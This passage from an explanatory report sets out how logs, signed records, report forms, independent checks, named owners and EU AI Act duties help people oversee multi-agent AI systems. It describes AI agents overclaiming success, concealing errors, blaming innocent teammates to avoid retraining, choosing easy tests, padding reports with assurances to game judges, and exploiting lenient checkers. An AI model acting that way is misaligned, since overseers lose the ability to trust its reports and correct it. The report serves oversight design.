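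Both studies also found that a model can judge worse when it reads other agents' conclusions before reaching its own. The auditor adopted the suspected origin, and the trading agents added the popular suspect. A private vote avoids this because the votes are counted without any model reading them. A judge can still use the agents' observations, such as a quantity that doesn't match the order, without knowing whom they suspect. Neither study tested combining an auditor that reads only observations with a separate count of private votes.

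The agents also had little reason to lie, because neither study made an agent worse off for being blamed. If developers retrained whichever agent was blamed, an agent trying to protect itself could still accuse an innocent teammate in a private vote, though it wouldn't know which suspect the others favored.

In the earlier shop example, three of the four agents ended up blaming the coder. If the owner had asked each agent privately, the planner and the tester would still have named the coder. But the coder had pointed to the missing specification, and the report writer's first draft had blamed the handoff. The resulting 2–2 tie would have given the owner a reason to open the planner's handoff message.

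## Designing reports, logs and duties so that an overseer can check them

The shop owner can open the planner's handoff message only if somebody stored it. Before any failure, developers decide what a system records, what its agents must report and who is responsible for the result. Each of these choices helps against some of the four behaviours and does little against the others.

### Logs that agents don't write

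If an agent writes its own log, the log can contain the same errors as its report. The runtime (the software that calls the tools and passes the messages) can keep a more accurate one because it carries out every call itself. Here is how it might record the tester's work in the shop example.

| Field | Sample entry | What it tells the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 88, step 31 | Which entries belong together |
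| Parent step | Step 12, the planner's handoff | Who asked for the work |
| Agent | tester-1 | Who did it |
| Version | Instructions 1.4, with the model's exact name | Whether the agent has changed since |
| Input | "Run all 12 billing tests" | What the agent tried to do |
| Result returned to the agent | "11 passed, 0 failed" | What the agent could have known |
| Error type | Timeout | What the runtime observed |

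An overseer can tell from the last two rows whether the tester concealed an error. In this version it didn't, because the timeout never reached its context. The log can show this only if it keeps the exact text the agent received, not a summary.

Such a log is most useful against overclaiming and blame shifting. It should include the agents' inputs, which helped the judge find the faulty step in Chen and colleagues' tests. If the log keeps each agent's first answer, it can also reveal deference.

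OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software records its activity, is developing common names for these fields. It records each operation as a *span*, which can point to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation, the model and the type of error. But the messages and system instructions are optional, so a developer can follow the conventions and still not store the handoff that would show the coder was not at fault. The agent's name is required only when it is available. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, tells its customers to give each agent a unique name, because otherwise eight coders could appear in the log as "coder".

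The conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.41 added a span for a whole workflow and required each tool-call span's name to include the tool's name. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. A team that compares logs over several months should therefore record which version it used. TinyFish notes that the fields identify the software that ran, but not who authorised it or under what limits.

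Full logs are also bulky and sensitive. OpenTelemetry once recorded every message as a separate event, but Greptime says long conversations produced too many events and searching them was painful. The shop's log would contain customers' names and orders. A developer can keep such content in a restricted store, put only a pointer in the main log and delete the content after a fixed period. Masking sensitive values is riskier, because masking the prices would have hidden the pricing error.

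### Whether people find errors in a clearer record

A complete log doesn't help an overseer who can't follow it. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns a finished run into a graph of clickable boxes, one for each step, that show the step's inputs and outputs. Twenty people who used agents at least weekly judged whether an agent had completed its task, and they were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

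| Error in the run | Correct without the graph | Correct with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent treated a fictional place on a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The user's prompt swapped the destinations of two groups of articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The user's prompt left out one of three lists | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the existing reviews but didn't filter them out | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

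The graph helped most when the error changed the shape of the work. A missing list appeared as a missing branch, but a step that accepts a fictional place looks the same as one that accepts a real place. The shop's error is similarly hard to see, because a graph of that run would show the planner, coder, tester and report writer in the right order, with nothing missing.

Accuracy also varied with how people checked. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23. People chose their own method, so part of the difference may be that more careful reviewers chose to compare sources. One participant likened accepting the result to trusting the summary on a bank statement without checking each entry. An interface could encourage comparison by placing the request, the result and the relevant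 log entry side by side.

Every run that Wu and colleagues used contained an error. Someone who rejected everything would have had a perfect score, so the study can't show whether the graph also leads people to reject good work.

### Links from claims to evidence

A report can link each claim to the log entries that support it. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn against treating everything an agent used as support for what it says. A tool's output can change an agent's decision without justifying it, and a false note in the agent's memory can cause an action even though it supports nothing.

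They also classify links by origin. The runtime can record a link directly, for example that a step read a certain file. A person or model can infer one afterwards, or the agent can declare one itself, which is the weakest kind. A program can partly check a declared link. If the tester cites step 31 for "all tests passed", the program can confirm that the step exists, that the tester ran it and that nobody changed the code afterwards. The program would also find the timeout. Someone still has to read the entry to decide whether it supports the claim. In Yang and colleagues' study, an agent checked an old version and reported the new one as healthy. A link that included the version number would have exposed this.

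Links help against overclaiming, but they can't expose a failure that the report leaves out, because there is no claim to link. To catch error concealment, a program has to list every error in the log and check whether the report mentions each one. Even this would miss the coder's remark about odd prices, which was a doubt in its working notes rather than a logged error.

Links alone can't settle blame either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that a log can record that a subagent sent a message, but not that the result would have been different without it. Somebody has to infer the message's effect or rerun the task. They found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from the recorded steps to the final claim, so the case for such links relies more on argument than on measurement. Linking every sentence would take a lot of work, so a developer might require links only for claims that somebody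 will act on.

### Signed entries and records that nobody can quietly rewrite

An overseer who reads a log has to trust whoever stores it. Cryptography can reduce this dependence. An agent can sign each message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Each log entry can also include a *hash* of the previous entry, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Anyone who alters entry 12 then has to recompute every later hash, and an outside witness who kept a copy of the latest hash will notice the change.

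*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ties every request between agents to the sender and its owner. In its example, a malicious agent asks an innocent one to carry out part of an attack, and the signed request proves who asked. Signatures would also help against disguises such as the Rust agent's plan, in Anthropic's experiment, to label its program "typescript". But the system assumes that users are trustworthy and that honest parties protect their keys, while compromised agents may share theirs. A signature also proves only which key signed a message, so the tester could still sign "all tests passed" when it was false.

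*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers a company whose agent processes invoices. If internal auditors check this agent with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's own logs, the audit gets the lowest grade for independence. With signed tool calls, a witnessed log and an auditing agent from another vendor, the audit is certain to detect any later rewriting of the log. It could still miss an instruction hidden in a supplier's note, which may fool both agents. If each agent missed the instruction 20% of the time and their errors were unrelated, both would miss it 4% of the time. The paper did not test this experimentally, and the 4% figure would be too low if models from different vendors tend to make the same mistakes.

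A fingerprint proves little about the claims around it, as a trial of AI auditors described in *CrossAudit* (2026) shows. The trial used 30 pieces of synthetic work, 20 of them with planted defects. The researchers published a fingerprint of the answer key in advance and called the trial "sealed". An agent from a second vendor then reviewed the trial and found that this description and several other claims did not hold up. The researchers accepted its findings in full and now present the results as exploratory.

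Signing records of agents' activity and protecting them against rewriting are still uncommon. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found no reports of either when they reviewed descriptions of systems that keep such records.

### Reports that separate observations from conclusions

A report form can have separate fields for what the agent did, what it saw, what failed or remained unchecked, and what it concludes. The third field matters most for preventing agents from hiding errors. In Sethi and colleagues' experiment, a required line on whether a retrieval had worked prevented most dishonest answers. Any suspicion about who is at fault should go in the last field, so that a developer can withhold it from an auditor. Arslan's auditor became much more accurate when it no longer saw the agents' wrong accusations.

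Correct accusations helped the same auditor, so deleting all accusations would remove that help too. One untested compromise is to show the auditor the accusations only after it has recorded its own verdict. It might still abandon a correct verdict, but the overseer would have both verdicts.

A form doesn't stop an agent from choosing convenient observations or from writing "nothing failed" out of habit, so someone should compare a random sample of forms with the log. Longer reports also undo part of the saving that led developers to use summaries. The agent could save the full form to a file and send the orchestrator only the status, the failures and the file's location.

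### Checks before the system accepts "done"

Many orchestrators confirm only that an agent has finished its procedure. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, sketch a typical rule that counts a task as complete if the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no subtasks remain open and the agent has confirmed its status twice. A later program looks for the text "tests: pass" in the report. Neither check runs a test, so an agent that writes the right words can pass both.

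An independent check tests the result itself, so it doesn't depend on what the agent says. This makes it the most direct defence against overclaiming. In the pull-request case, opening the pull request would have revealed the conflicts. However, such a check doesn't identify who caused a fault, and some results, such as a market analysis, have no state that a program can check.

Checks can also be wrong. *Veritas* (2026) used an AI auditor to examine the official checking programs of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for agents. The auditor read each program's code and wrote answers to test where it separated success from failure. In 27 of 82 tasks, running these answers confirmed that the checker accepted a wrong one or rejected a correct one. Across the benchmarks in the study, most of the defects made checkers too lenient. The auditor was searching for weak points, so the result doesn't mean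 that a third of ordinary verdicts are wrong. But an agent in training can find the same weak points if exploiting them earns it a reward.

The agents under inspection also shouldn't choose the checks, as Reboot's manager agent did when it limited its reviewers to tests that already passed.

### Agents that learn to look good in the log

Once developers reward agents for clean logs, agents may learn to produce clean logs instead of good work. They can't easily change the runtime's records, but they choose which actions to take. An agent could run an easy test to leave a "passed" entry, or open a file briefly so it can truthfully claim to have opened it. Its written reasoning is even easier to shape. Wang, Zhang and colleagues class links based on stated reasoning as "declared", because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a note it never mentions.

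The evidence that this will happen is indirect. In the Qwen-AgentWorld case, a model learned to add assurances of success because a model judge scored them highly. Developers could reduce the risk by keeping some checks secret from the agents and out of training. They should also avoid penalising agents for failures they admit, because that would teach them to hide failures.

### A named owner and the "responsibility vacuum"

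Somebody also has to be responsible for the whole result. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, the most reliable remedy was to give one coder that duty and every coder a safety document. This helps with faults that fall between the agents' parts. But an agent can't answer to customers or a court, so a company also needs a person in charge.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this person's approval can become empty. They define *authority* as the formal right to make a decision, and *capacity* as the ability to work out, in the time available, what the decision does and how it could fail. A *responsibility vacuum* exists for a decision *D* if it has been carried out and nobody has both:

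Occurred(*D*) and, for every *E*, not [Authority(*E*, *D*) and Capacity(*E*, *D*)].

Suppose that agents propose 120 changes a day and a reviewer needs 24 minutes to understand each one. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer can properly examine 20. A reviewer who must approve all 120 has four minutes for each, and so comes to rely on signals such as a green tick from the automated checks. After a failure, the reviewer points to the checks, but the checks depended on a status that an agent reported, and the orchestrator confirmed only that the agent had followed the procedure.

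They also argue that adding more automated checks widens the gap, because reviewers look at more ticks and spend less time on the code. They offer no data for this, and their examples are schematic. Automated checks may prevent failures even as they reduce reviewers' understanding, so a company could have both safer software and a larger vacuum. Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues often skipped the details even with only two or three runs to review, which suggests that giving people fewer decisions wouldn't by itself make them check properly.

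Romanchuk and Bondar see three ways out: slow the agents down, make a person responsible for a whole batch of decisions, or let the system decide and hold the organisation liable. A batch owner can't understand every change either, but can examine a random sample. If 5% of changes have a serious fault, a sample of 60 will include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

If only 0.1% have one, the probability is about 6%. An owner can therefore learn from sampling that a team's work is often bad, but will usually miss a rare disaster. Changes that could cause a disaster need individual review.

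### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these designs in systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The shop's program would probably not be classed as high-risk. The Act divides the duties between *providers*, who put a system on the market or into service under their own name, and *deployers*, who use it professionally.

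Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major modifications, and help providers and deployers monitor the system. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Article 12 doesn't mention messages between agents, so providers have to judge whether the article's purposes require them to log handoffs.

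Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, the guide to a logging tool, explains that Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 26, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires deployers to do the same with logs under their control. Claude Code deletes subagents' transcripts after 30 days by default, which would be too soon if those transcripts were part of a high-risk system's logs.

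Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises that an organisation chart is not enough evidence of this, and that a deployer should be able to say who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and who takes over if a problem escalates. These duties address part of the responsibility vacuum, but they set no minimum time for each decision.

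None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, last updated October 2026).

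One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows an officially published *harmonised standard* is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The European Commission asked for such standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament reports that the first, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and that the others were still in development. Providers therefore have to plan their logging without a finished standard for it.

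### The billing program again

If the shop's developer had used these designs, the planner would have had to link each requirement in the owner's request to a task. The note about cents would have had no task, so the gap would have been visible before anybody wrote code. If the planner had also left the note off its own list, a separate comparison with the owner's request could still have found the omission.

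The coder's form would have had a field for anything unexpected. The coder could have reported the odd prices there or left the field blank, but a blank field would have contradicted its working notes in the log. A program that looks only for logged errors would miss that contradiction, which makes this the weakest point in the arrangement. The tester would have had to cite step 31, which has "timeout" in its error field. The report writer could not have written "fully tested", because it had no completed test on real orders to cite. Its first draft after the failure, which blamed the handoff, would have stayed on record next to its final answer.

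A trial run would have caught the error even if all four reports had been false. Before charging anybody, the program could calculate the amounts for some past orders, and the person responsible for the release could compare them with what those customers had owed. If one order in ten listed its prices in cents, a random sample of ten orders would include none of them about 35% of the time. Picking some orders from each period would avoid this. The comparison would reveal that the charges were a hundred times too high, and the person could then find the cause in the stored handoff.
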